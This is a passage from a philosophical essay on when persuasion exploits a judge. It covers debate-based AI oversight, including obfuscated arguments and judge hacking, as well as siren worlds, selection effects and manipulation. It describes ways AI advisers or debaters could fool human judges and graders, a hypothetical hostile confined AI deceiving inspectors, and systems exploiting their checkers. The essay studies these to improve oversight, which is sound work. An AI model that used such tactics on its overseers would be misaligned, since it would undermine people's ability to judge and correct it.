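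Some participants may have had no settled view to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who rate AI answers often respond without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If a person has no stable verdict, a gap between J and R may just be fluctuation. Hall and colleagues are more charitable about their own participants, suggesting that a readiness to see the other side of a hard moral question may be a form of openness.

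### Choosing the procedure

Even if nobody tampers with a person's reflection, different procedures may lead to different conclusions. Carlsmith imagines two versions of himself who learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences, but in a different order, and come to value different things. Experiments on order effects make this plausible, at least on a small scale. If R(p₁, x) agrees with J(x) and R(p₂, x) does not, x is a good argument under procedure p₁ and an exploit under p₂.

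Carlsmith doubts that it would be enough for p to supply all the information, even though order would then no longer matter. On the view he is examining, facts can't determine what a person should want for its own sake. If she is torn between surgery for a few and a familiar nurse for many when she knows only some of the facts, she may still be torn when she knows them all. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give her intuitions against her principles, and whether she reflects alone or in argument with others.

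These decisions in writing p can determine whether an input counts as an exploit. Rawls leaves out judgments that people make while upset or frightened. One of Carlsmith's examples points the other way. Denny is about to buy a $10,000 piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Calm and vividness both seem like improvements on ordinary thinking, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the adviser's story of a single death. If good reflection requires calm, the story is an exploit that the councillor should set aside before she judges, whereas if it requires vividness, the story gave her what she had been missing.

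One option is to use whatever reflection procedure the councillor currently endorses. But she may endorse several that conflict, and this standard makes her preferences about reflection the one thing she can't be wrong about. Some people would choose a procedure that ended inquiry early and left them permanently deceived. Letting her idealized self choose instead is circular. Carlsmith compares it to defining the best voting procedure as the one that the best voting procedure would elect. He concludes that self-endorsement is too easy to achieve to serve as the test, since many procedures would lead people to endorse them, including one that turned people into paperclip maximisers and convinced them that they had discovered the truth.

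This choice also gives interested parties a reason to influence the standard. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an AI system still learning its values from people already has some values, and so has a motive to manipulate the learning. The same reasoning applies to an adviser that its makers reward whenever J(x) agrees with R(p, x). It can earn the reward by giving arguments that survive reflection, or by influencing how people reflect.

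### Whether the idealized self has authority

Even if everyone agreed on a procedure and it gave a single answer, the person might still ask why that answer should count as hers. David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed adviser would have to know what every life open to her is like from the inside, and that one mind can't combine this knowledge for some of these lives. What it is like to live in a closed religious community, for instance, depends partly on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel also suggested that such an adviser might see her ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury. Connie Rosati objected the following year that so much information would change someone's personality and concerns. The result might be a different person, with no special standing to decide what is good for the first.

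Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. In galaxy Joe's ideal world, light bounces among tiny mirror-like machines that are probably not conscious and that compute something he can't explain to the original Joe. He insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't see what would settle whether galaxy Joe has understood something precious or has simply become an alien. He adds that few of us would decide whether to put down a dog by deferring to what it would want if it had a godlike intellect.

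In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) reaches a similar worry through a series of small steps. He imagines wanting to be more altruistic and becoming so. His new self wants to extend the same concern to animals, the next to all living things, and a later one to everything that exists, including rocks. The seventh Armstrong, distressed that living things keep destroying one another and the rocks, decides to end all life and preserve what remains. Each version becomes what the previous one wanted to be, yet the first Armstrong finds the last one's values appalling. He sees no reason to give them credit for having grown out of his own, and says that if reflection leads there, he will have to change how he reflects.

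One reader replied that many starting points may well lead to a few satisfactory endpoints, so a surprising endpoint doesn't prove that the process is faulty. Another, in the comments on *Mahatma Armstrong*, suggested simulating an argument between the first self and the seventh, and accepting the seventh's values only if the first is convinced. This gives the original person a say, but it makes the test depend on whether she can resist a far more capable persuader, which is the situation that raised the worry about exploits.

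Carlsmith responds by treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person may heed or ignore, and he denies that any of them settles what she should value. If he is right, R(p, x) is evidence about an exploit but can't define one. Its weight as evidence also depends on how much p changes her. She is plainly the same person after a night's sleep, but sleep will undo only a clumsy exploit. A procedure powerful enough to undo a subtle exploit may produce someone whose opinion she has no reason to accept.

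### Three repairs and what they cost

Asking for the person's verdict before she encounters x keeps x from influencing it. She decides in advance what would count as a fair way to change her mind. The question has to be about the method rather than the conclusion, because the councillor opposed the hospital before her hour and would have called any change of mind a mistake. Even then, she can't always judge a method without experiencing it. Carlsmith describes an altruist who learns that a certain novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, would turn her into an egoist. She can predict the change accurately and still not know whether the book would brainwash her or show her a better way to live. Some philosophers hold that becoming a parent is similar, because nobody can evaluate the experience before having it. Asking beforehand therefore protects best against exploits in the same cases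 where a person is most likely to reject a surprising truth.

John Christman's historical condition, from 1991, concerns how the view came about. A desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing that inhibits self-reflection may explain her lack of resistance. This catches the glued slip, assuming that people would object to acquiring a moral opinion in that way, and it catches the flattery that a comparison of J with R would miss. A fully brainwashed person might approve of her own history, however, and disqualifying her approval requires saying which influences inhibit reflection and which improve it, so the original question returns on a smaller scale. The condition may also exclude too much.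 Carlsmith mentions a test on which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, and notes that people become attached to their home towns by such a process. Few would give up the attachment on hearing that they would have loved another town as much.

The remaining repair is to require agreement across a set P of procedures. If R(p, x) is the same verdict v for every p in P, and J(x) is not v, then x is an exploit. No single procedure has to be the right one, and nobody can choose the verdict by making a small change to one of them. Carlsmith thinks some agreement is likely, since hardly any plausible idealized version of him would devote itself to eating bricks. But the definition gives no answer where the procedures disagree, and they are most likely to disagree about values. Choosing P also brings back the earlier difficulty, because someone has to exclude the procedures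 that amount to brainwashing. Agreement could also result from an exploit strong enough to work on every version of the person, as Carlsmith notes.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed a less ambitious chain of small improvements, starting with the most obvious defects in a person's situation, in which the person at each step endorses the next. Carlsmith called this a reasonable heuristic. The example of the seven Armstrongs counts only against following such a chain very far, not against taking its first step or two. The commenter also agreed that it doesn't really work to define the good as what an idealized self would judge good.

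### The councillor's verdict after reflection

For the councillor, a modest set of procedures might include a night's sleep, an independent check of the adviser's figures, and an hour with the best advocate of the clinics while she is alert. If the adviser had persuaded her by showing her records of patients, she would probably still favour the hospital after all of these, provided the records were accurate and representative. If the adviser had told her the story of a death and waited until she was tired, she might go back to favouring the clinics once she had rested and heard the other side properly. The criterion would then separate two cases that looked identical when she left the room, and her colleagues could apply the test without agreeing about the hospital.

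The criterion might not separate the two histories. Her support for the hospital could survive every procedure in the second history too, either because the hospital is the better plan or because she has since defended it in public and grown attached to it. The choice-blindness experiments make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Either way, J and R would agree and the criterion would clear the adviser. Christman's condition does better here. If she saw the transcript, with a note of when the adviser chose to bring up the case for the clinics, she might well object to the timing while still favouring the hospital. If someone had asked her beforehand, she would probably have ruled out that tactic and allowed the records.

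None of this settles how she should weigh better surgery against a nearby nurse. A week on a surgical ward might confirm her support for the hospital, and a week of home visits with the nurse might end it. Both are reasonable ways to reflect, and which one comes last may affect her verdict more than anything the adviser did. Her colleagues could each reasonably prefer the week that favours their side. The criterion can't be applied to this part of her verdict until someone chooses between them, and the council has no neutral way to choose.

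## Arguments that a competent critic could expose: the theory

The council has no neutral way to choose how the councillor should reflect, but it can let someone who favours the clinics answer the adviser in front of her. That suggests another definition. An argument is misleading if a critic as able as its author could make a reply that reverses the judge's verdict, and no further reply would restore it. J(x) is again the judge's first verdict, and J(x, y, z) is her verdict after the critic's reply y and the author's answer z. With one reply on each side, x is misleading when

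there is some y such that, for every z, J(x, y, z) ≠ J(x).

In longer exchanges, the critic likewise needs a good reply to every answer the author could give. The definition still compares the judge with herself, but it now takes into account the best case an opponent could put to her. An input can meet the definition even if no opponent has appeared and the judge feels no doubt.

Suppose the adviser tells the councillor about a woman who died of a stroke because her clinic couldn't treat it, and the councillor decides to support the hospital. A critic replies that the hospital plans include no stroke unit, so an ambulance would still have had to take the woman to the city. The councillor switches back to supporting the clinics. The adviser answers that the plans add a stroke unit in the second year, and the councillor supports the hospital again. The critic then produces a letter in which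 the health ministry refuses to pay for the unit, and the adviser has no answer, so the story of the death was misleading. If the ministry had agreed to pay, the misleading argument would have been the critic's first reply, so the definition can't stop at the first reversal.

If the adviser had shown her patients' records instead, the critic might have objected that they came from one bad winter. The adviser could then have produced five more years of records, leaving the critic with nothing to add. A surprising truth can therefore pass the test. Flattery also passes, as it did when the standard was a true label, if it leads her to a view no critic can undermine.

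### Debate as a game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both systems may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

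In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line through the tree of possible arguments and leaves out others, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debater who abandons their answer, for instance by proposing Hawaii instead, loses. If both sides play as well as possible, the single line is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game.

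The mathematical version replaces the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of the question, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using an amount of memory that grows polynomially, even if the time it needs grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. Working alone, H can't be expected to answer such questions. With two debaters, Alice wins under perfect play exactly when

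∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

which means that she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on until H rules in her favour. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE question can take this form for some suitable H and a polynomial number of statements. Optimal play therefore lets a polynomial-time judge decide any question in PSPACE.

Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 30 rounds the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that one number is prime.

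Bob must always know which half contains the error, so the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes the mathematician can choose H to fit the question, whereas the council can't choose its judge that way. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and leave open whether human judges are good enough for it to apply.

### Flaws that neither side can find

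In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported, after trials with human debaters, that assuming unlimited computing power was a problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained an error, though neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes nobody knows. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime by using a test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, because finding factors is so plainly harder than running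 the test. Arguments about physics problems worried them more, because there they could see no such difference between the honest and dishonest versions.

The author picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should give real support to the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The author then defends it with another subclaim of the same kind, defends that one the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the argument will probably come to include false claims, but the author never learns which ones they are, so an equally able critic is no better able to find them.

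The judge sees a long argument. One debater says a flaw is unlikely, and the other says there probably is one. Suppose one of the argument's 1,000 steps is false. Checking 20 steps at random will expose it 2% of the time. In an honest argument of the same length, 20 checks would find nothing, so the judge usually can't tell the two arguments apart. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These conclusions have a reasonably short proof that a polynomial-time checker using random numbers can verify with high probability.

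This result is awkward for the critic criterion. An obfuscated argument clearly wins assent without merit, but no equally able critic can reverse the verdict, so under the criterion it doesn't count as adversarial. Giving the critic unlimited ability would correct the classification, but nobody could then carry out the test. A judge could distrust all long arguments, but she would then reject many truths. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't break down into steps a layperson can check in a reasonable time. For example, a nurse may know from thirty years of home visits that her oldest patients won't travel to a hospital, and still lose a debate about it.

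Their trials also produced arguments in which every claim was correct but the whole gave a false impression, like the accurate but out-of-context quotations in Sunstein's campaign advertisement. A critic who must attack a single claim can't find a false one in such an argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore also let the critic dispute which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. They used "better" rather than "true" throughout because debaters can argue endlessly about whether an ambiguous sentence is true.

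### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making one debater write out the entire argument. The debaters and the judge start with a plan in ordinary language. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, the plan is to review the research by finding the studies, dropping any with clear flaws, keeping only randomised trials of at least six weeks, and analysing those that remain. Debater A carries out the plan and records each of its T steps. Debater B reads the record and names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

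The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. An error can't stay hidden because it must be in one of the recorded steps, and B has time to examine them all.

People disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so A states the probability that a person would see one, for instance 3/4. If B objects, several people look at the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so in a plan with T judgments, an error of about 1/T in each could change the conclusion completely. The result therefore assumes that changing the probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most Kδ, and the number of human judgments needed grows with K².

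The method also assumes that a person could have checked the whole argument, given enough time, and that the debaters can predict what people would say at each step. It treats those human judgments as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could work with a judge who gets some questions wrong. The debate establishes the conclusion a person would reach by checking every step, which is R(p, x) for one very long procedure p. Debate needs much less human checking than that procedure, but the reference standard is still reflective endorsement.

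### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

A complete written argument about something as messy as a hospital would be enormous. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that examine only part of the argument, and gives the critic an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice chooses one to pursue, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. This continues until a human judges the last, smallest claim. Alice scores when Bob's probabilities in one round conflict with those in the next, or with the human's judgment at the end, but only if she has named the direction of his error.

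Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she does the same in the next round, it will be off by about a hundredth, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, Bob can cast heavy doubt on it by raising mild doubt about each one, even when all ten are true. To be sure of winning, Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. When the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. If Alice argues that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4,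 because overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies.

An honest prover can do well against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim in it. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power does well on average, whether or not the argument is stable. The method therefore rejects unstable arguments, including true ones. Mathematical proofs are likely to be rejected because one false step can ruin a proof, and a surprising truth that depends on a long chain of reasoning would lose for the same reason.

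The guarantee also covers only the average question, not each one, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number has to stay small. An undetected error in how an earlier preprint of the paper defined stability made its main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors made the correction, which appears in a version dated July 2026.

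*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed the first two limits for the same class of problems. After Alice breaks down her claim, Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to single subclaims, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. Suppose Alice supports a claim by counting 66 of 99 published papers in its favour. If most of the papers are really against the claim, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so picking one of the 66 at random exposes an error more than a quarter of the time. If she had counted only 50, one error could have reversed the majority and Bob would have had to check all 50, so the rules forbid an argument that close.

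When the debate has d layers, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three layers, that is one chance in 64, so about 300 runs would catch it 99% of the time. By comparison, a three-layer tree with 99 branches at each step has roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom to check. On each question, honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people questions. The debate result is the most useful of the theoretical results for the critic criterion because a critic doesn't need to know where the flaw is, provided that the argument would fail only if many of its parts were wrong.

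### Judges who make mistakes

All of these guarantees assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) drops that assumption. In its setup, a person carries out the checks and may do so badly, so the guarantees depend on two figures that each user has to supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A hospital could estimate both for checks on death rates by using claims whose truth it already knows, but this wouldn't work for claims about how to weigh surgery against a familiar nurse, because nobody has a set of such claims known to be false.

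*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies debaters who don't know how the judge decides and must learn it from her verdicts, one question at a time, without ever seeing the right answers. Wrong verdicts can do more damage in this setting than wrong labels do in standard online learning, where the learner sees labels and k wrong ones add little more than k mistakes over a long run. The paper constructs cases in which the best debaters make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × k. It also describes problems that opposing debaters can't learn to solve but cooperating debaters can. Finally, it points out that a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it, so there may be arguments that a critic could expose in theory but that no training method could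 produce a critic to expose.

### When no final question has a true answer

The prime-counting debate ends with a question whose answer anyone can check, and the counts for the two halves must add up to the total. A debate between the councillor and her colleagues about death rates or the ministry's letter can end in much the same way. But a dispute about values ends with a question such as whether saving one life matters more than a hundred people's weekly visits from a nurse they know. The councillor's answer is then the only standard, and nothing guarantees that her answers to several such questions will be consistent.

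The hospital's advocate might say that no number of pleasant visits outweighs a life. The clinics' advocate replies that by this rule the council should close the library and buy ambulances, which the judge doesn't want. The hospital's advocate then asks whether she would tell the dead woman's family that the library mattered more. Each reply points out a consequence she dislikes, and her verdict may change every time. If the rules fix the number of statements, one side still has a winning strategy, because every finite game of this kind has one. But the hospital's advocate may have it when there are six statements, and the clinics' advocate when there are seven. The length of the debate would then determine whether the original argument was misleading.

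Irving and colleagues write that debate isn't working if each new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end, and that one can detect this by asking for her opinion along the way. They also allow a debater to argue that nobody can settle the question, for instance because Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. The opponent must then find an advantage that the judge doesn't regard as incomparable with something on the other side. In the clinic case, such a debate might expose an adviser who had presented the choice as obvious. It wouldn't settle how the councillor should vote, and debaters could overuse this argument, since they can plead uncertainty about almost anything.

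The critic can also exploit the judge. Suppose the councillor has accepted the six years of patients' records, and the critic tells her that people in the villages will remember her as the woman who took away their nurse. She changes her mind, and rereading the records doesn't restore her earlier view. The criterion now classes the records as misleading. Irving and colleagues suggest keeping statements short to make such tactics harder to use, and they expect the other debater to win by pointing them out. This works only if the councillor can discount the remark once she has been warned. Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls AI systems' exploitation of such biases "judge hacking".

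Matching the debaters in skill, as Irving and colleagues recommend, stops one from winning just by being cleverer, but the judge's weaknesses can still favour one side. If the councillor dreads blame more than she fears distant deaths, two equally skilled debaters who use every means available will tend to leave her favouring the clinics. On factual questions, researchers can detect such a tilt by counting how often the side with the true answer wins, as trials of debate with people and models usually do. They can't do this for disputes about values, where they have no true answer to check against. Irving and colleagues also ask whether debate could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They suggest testing topics on which people's answers are prone to bias and measuring whether longer debates reduce it, but someone would first have to decide which answers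 are biased.

The definition's phrase "as able as its author" is also a problem because it makes the classification depend on who wrote the argument. A flawed case for the hospital would be misleading if a brilliant adviser wrote it, since an equally brilliant critic could expose it, but the same case might not count as misleading if a dull adviser wrote it. Using the best critic available would make the classification depend on the date instead. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem would have passed the test for eleven years, until someone found the error. Even a better critic may not help if the judge can't follow the arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a person may be unable to tell truth from a sophisticated lie once both go beyond what she can reason through.

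A moving standard does little harm in mathematics, because the later critic finds a real gap that everyone can then see. The same is true of the parts of the clinic case that depend on records, budgets and letters. But suppose a more capable adviser persuades the councillor next year to care less about having a nurse nearby, and no critic can talk her out of it. The criterion would then class the arguments that had kept her loyal to the clinics as misleading, and she would have no way to tell whether the new adviser had found a flaw in them or was only more persuasive.

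## How an argument was selected: the theory

Even if no critic can answer the new adviser, the councillor can still ask how its argument was selected. In an hour, the adviser can present only a small part of what could be said about a hospital, so the content has to be selected somehow. The selection process is the search, training or editing that picks one output over the alternatives, and another definition of an exploit depends on it. Let A(x) be the probability that an input x wins the judge's assent, and M(x) its merit as a reason for its conclusion. Under this definition, an input is adversarial if the process picked it because A(x) was high and not because M(x) was, regardless of its content.

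This definition handles two cases that definitions based on a true label or a period of reflection both get wrong. An honest study with an unlucky sample isn't an exploit, because nobody chose the sample for its effect on the reader. Flattery that an adviser chose for its effect on the councillor is an exploit, even if it leads her to the right view. Her colleagues could also find out what a process rewarded without agreeing about the hospital. The drawback is that two advisers may use exactly the same words, yet only one of them counts as exploiting her.

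### What the same words are worth

The same words can be strong evidence for a claim when one speaker says them and evidence against it when another does. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds that the coin favours heads are 2³, or 8 to 1. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds that it favours heads are 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16. A listener who doesn't know the rule can't tell which odds to use.

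LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* uses that phrase for evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The arithmetic for handling it is Bayes's theorem, which in terms of odds is

P(H | e) / P(¬H | e) = P(H) / P(¬H) × P(e | H) / P(e | ¬H).

Here H is a claim, and e is the event that this source made this case for it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the adviser can produce a convincing case for the hospital 90% of the time when the hospital is the better plan, and 90% of the time when it is the worse one. The ratio is 1, so a convincing case from the adviser should not change the councillor's belief. If the second figure were 30%, the ratio would be 3, and a councillor who gave the hospital a 30% chance of being the better plan should raise that to about 56%. Experiments that have real systems argue for both true and false claims can test how close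 their ratios come to 1.

Yudkowsky's main example is a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. By law, the arguer may make only true statements, but he may leave facts out. The arguer mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. In the comments, Yudkowsky explained that a buyer's confidence should rise as the arguer makes point after point and drop sharply when he stops, because he would have continued if he had more to say. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer just after he announced which box he favoured. The buyer should then stay at 50%, since the announcement shows only who paid the arguer.

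A weak case from someone who was motivated to find a strong one can therefore count against its conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* models each argument as a number drawn from a normal distribution, and a person's belief as an estimate of the mean. A number below the estimate ordinarily lowers it. But someone who knows that the speaker has withheld numbers may correctly raise the estimate instead, presumably because a speaker who wanted to lower it would have shown the lowest numbers available. If an adviser built to promote hospitals could offer the councillor nothing better than one sad story, she would have some reason to keep the clinics.

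### A prosecutor who tells no lies

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 that a speaker can benefit from selection even when the listener knows the selection rule and reasons perfectly. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. He picks an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in every seven innocent defendants.

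Out of 100 defendants, the investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When it implicates a defendant, the judge correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 30/60, or 50%, and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, of whom only 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and made the same number of mistakes, 30, so the prosecutor's work has neither helped nor harmed her. A thorough investigation would have produced 30 convictions and no mistakes.

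The prosecutor chose his investigation for its effect on the verdict, so the definition counts his reports as adversarial. That seems too harsh, because an exploit is supposed to work through a weakness in how someone judges, and this judge has none, since every probability she holds is correct. She would be exploited if she believed the investigation was thorough, because she would then take a 50% chance of guilt for certainty. Her mistake would be about how the prosecutor had selected his evidence.

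### The best of a hundred plans

The same thing happens when a process selects on a judge's own ratings. Suppose that 100 plans have true values V, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge gives each plan the score S = V + E, where E is her error, drawn independently from the same distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the best score averages 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5. Because V and E have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average. The winning plan is worth about 1.8 on average, and the rest of its score is error.

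A judge who takes the winning score at face value will overestimate the plan on average, but if she knows how large her errors tend to be, she can correct for this by halving the score. The halved score is right on average however many plans the process searched, because selecting on scores alone uses no information about her errors that she lacks. With 10,000 plans, the best score averages about 5.4, half of it is still error, and the plan is worth about 2.7. Here, selecting harder purely for approval gives her better plans.

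Halving the score fails if the selector can see the errors. If it picks the plan with the largest error, the score averages 2.5 and the true value averages 0, but the judge thinks the plan is worth about 1.25. A selector can also mislead her with a plan that is sure to score well. About eight plans in 100 will score 2 or more, and the least valuable of those eight will be worth about 0.3 on average. If the selector shows her that plan, she will expect it to be worth at least 1. If she knew which rule the selector followed, she could correct for that too.

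These cases suggest a narrower definition. Write J(x, s) for the verdict that the judge would give on x if she also knew the selection process s. The input is an exploit if

J(x) ≠ J(x, s).

The prosecutor's judge already knows s, so her verdict doesn't change and nobody has exploited her. The judge who halves a score would change her estimate if she learned that the selector sees her errors. In the clinic case, the councillor might learn that the adviser had tried 100 stories on people like her and kept the one that moved them most. She could then give the story less weight without deciding how much a nearby nurse matters. But the narrower definition again depends entirely on what she would conclude. It misses flattery whenever she would have supported the hospital anyway, and it assumes that she can undo the effect of a story once she knows why she heard it.

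### Searching for whatever passes inspection

In AI safety, a siren world is a possible future that becomes more attractive the longer people inspect it, but contains misery in details too fine for them ever to examine. A thought experiment imagines a hostile AI whose makers have confined it to designing future worlds, and who carry out the design that human inspectors approve. The AI designs a siren world. Each doubt the inspectors have leads to a new insight that resolves it, and they feel that they are learning what they have always valued.

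The argument also works without the AI. If such a world is possible, a search through every possible world for the one that inspectors like best may find it, even if nobody meant the inspectors harm. The search will also find "marketing worlds", where nothing terrible is hidden but everything serves to look good. People in a marketing world might constantly announce that they are happy, in case somebody is watching. A good world would probably score lower because its people wouldn't bother to do this.

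This argument has to assume that some tricks raise a plan's score far more than real merit could. In the best-of-100 example, searching more plans did no harm because very large errors were as rare as very large values. Suppose now that one plan in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its value. A search of 100 plans usually includes no plan with the trick, and its winner is worth about 1.6 on average. A search of 10,000 includes about ten such plans, and one of them wins but is worth only about 1.1, so the wider search produces a worse plan. Such tricks seem likely to exist when humans judge whole future worlds, though nobody has measured this.

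One proposed remedy is to stop at the first world that the inspectors find good enough. Another is to consider only the results of, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, worlds. That is a tiny fraction of all possible worlds, but whether it is small enough depends on how rare the tricks are. A narrow search also has less chance of finding anything very good.

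A related argument concerns the aims of an AI rather than the size of a search. Suppose that engineers build an AI whose only aim is to propose plans that a grader will rate highly, where the grader may be a person, a program or an imagined panel of wise people. Any error that raises the grader's rating then serves that aim. One illustration compares a child who wants to work hard at school with a child who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike until the second child notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. As he comes to understand her better, his behaviour has less to do with work.

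This argument doesn't apply to every use of ratings. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating, but he wants the fun itself and would be sorry if he had misjudged it. Critics replied that any agent relies on some internal estimate, which can also be wrong. The defence was that an agent has reason to look for such errors if it is pursuing the rating, but to avoid them if it is pursuing the thing being rated.

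That difference suggests a test for the clinic adviser. Suppose the councillor misreads a table in the hospital's favour. An adviser whose goal was to help her judge the evidence well would correct her, while one whose goal was only to win her support would let the mistake stand. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI systems checked by other AI systems. A system is more likely to exploit its checker if training rewards it according to the checker's output, and less likely to if it pursues a goal largely independent of that output.

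### Influence that doesn't follow reasons

Two philosophers' definitions of manipulation include this concern with selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moti Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". He added that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality, so an impeccable argument can be manipulative if its being a good reason played no part in the speaker's choice. Michael Klenk's 2022 definition doesn't require the failure to be deliberate. In Klenk's view, a manipulator is negligent and uses a method without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the target.

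Negligence is a more useful idea than intention for machines. An adviser may have nothing anyone would call an intention to mislead, even though its training rewarded assent whether or not its methods revealed reasons. Klenk's account also handles the preacher who sincerely believes in hell better than the subjective trickery accounts do. If he terrifies children because fear raises attendance, and would do the same for any other doctrine, he is manipulating them, however sincere he is. If he chose the sermon because he thinks fear helps them see a real danger, it does not seem to count as manipulation under Klenk's definition.

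Like Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, both definitions have to specify which reasons count. The choice matters little for the death rates, because an adviser that tracks any kind of reason would say something different if the figures were different. But there is no correct figure for how much weight to give a nearby nurse, so we can't ask what the adviser would have said had it been different. We can ask whether the adviser would have argued differently if the councillor had different priorities, but a missionary who wants to change those priorities would deny that they are the right thing to track.

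### Models trained on human approval

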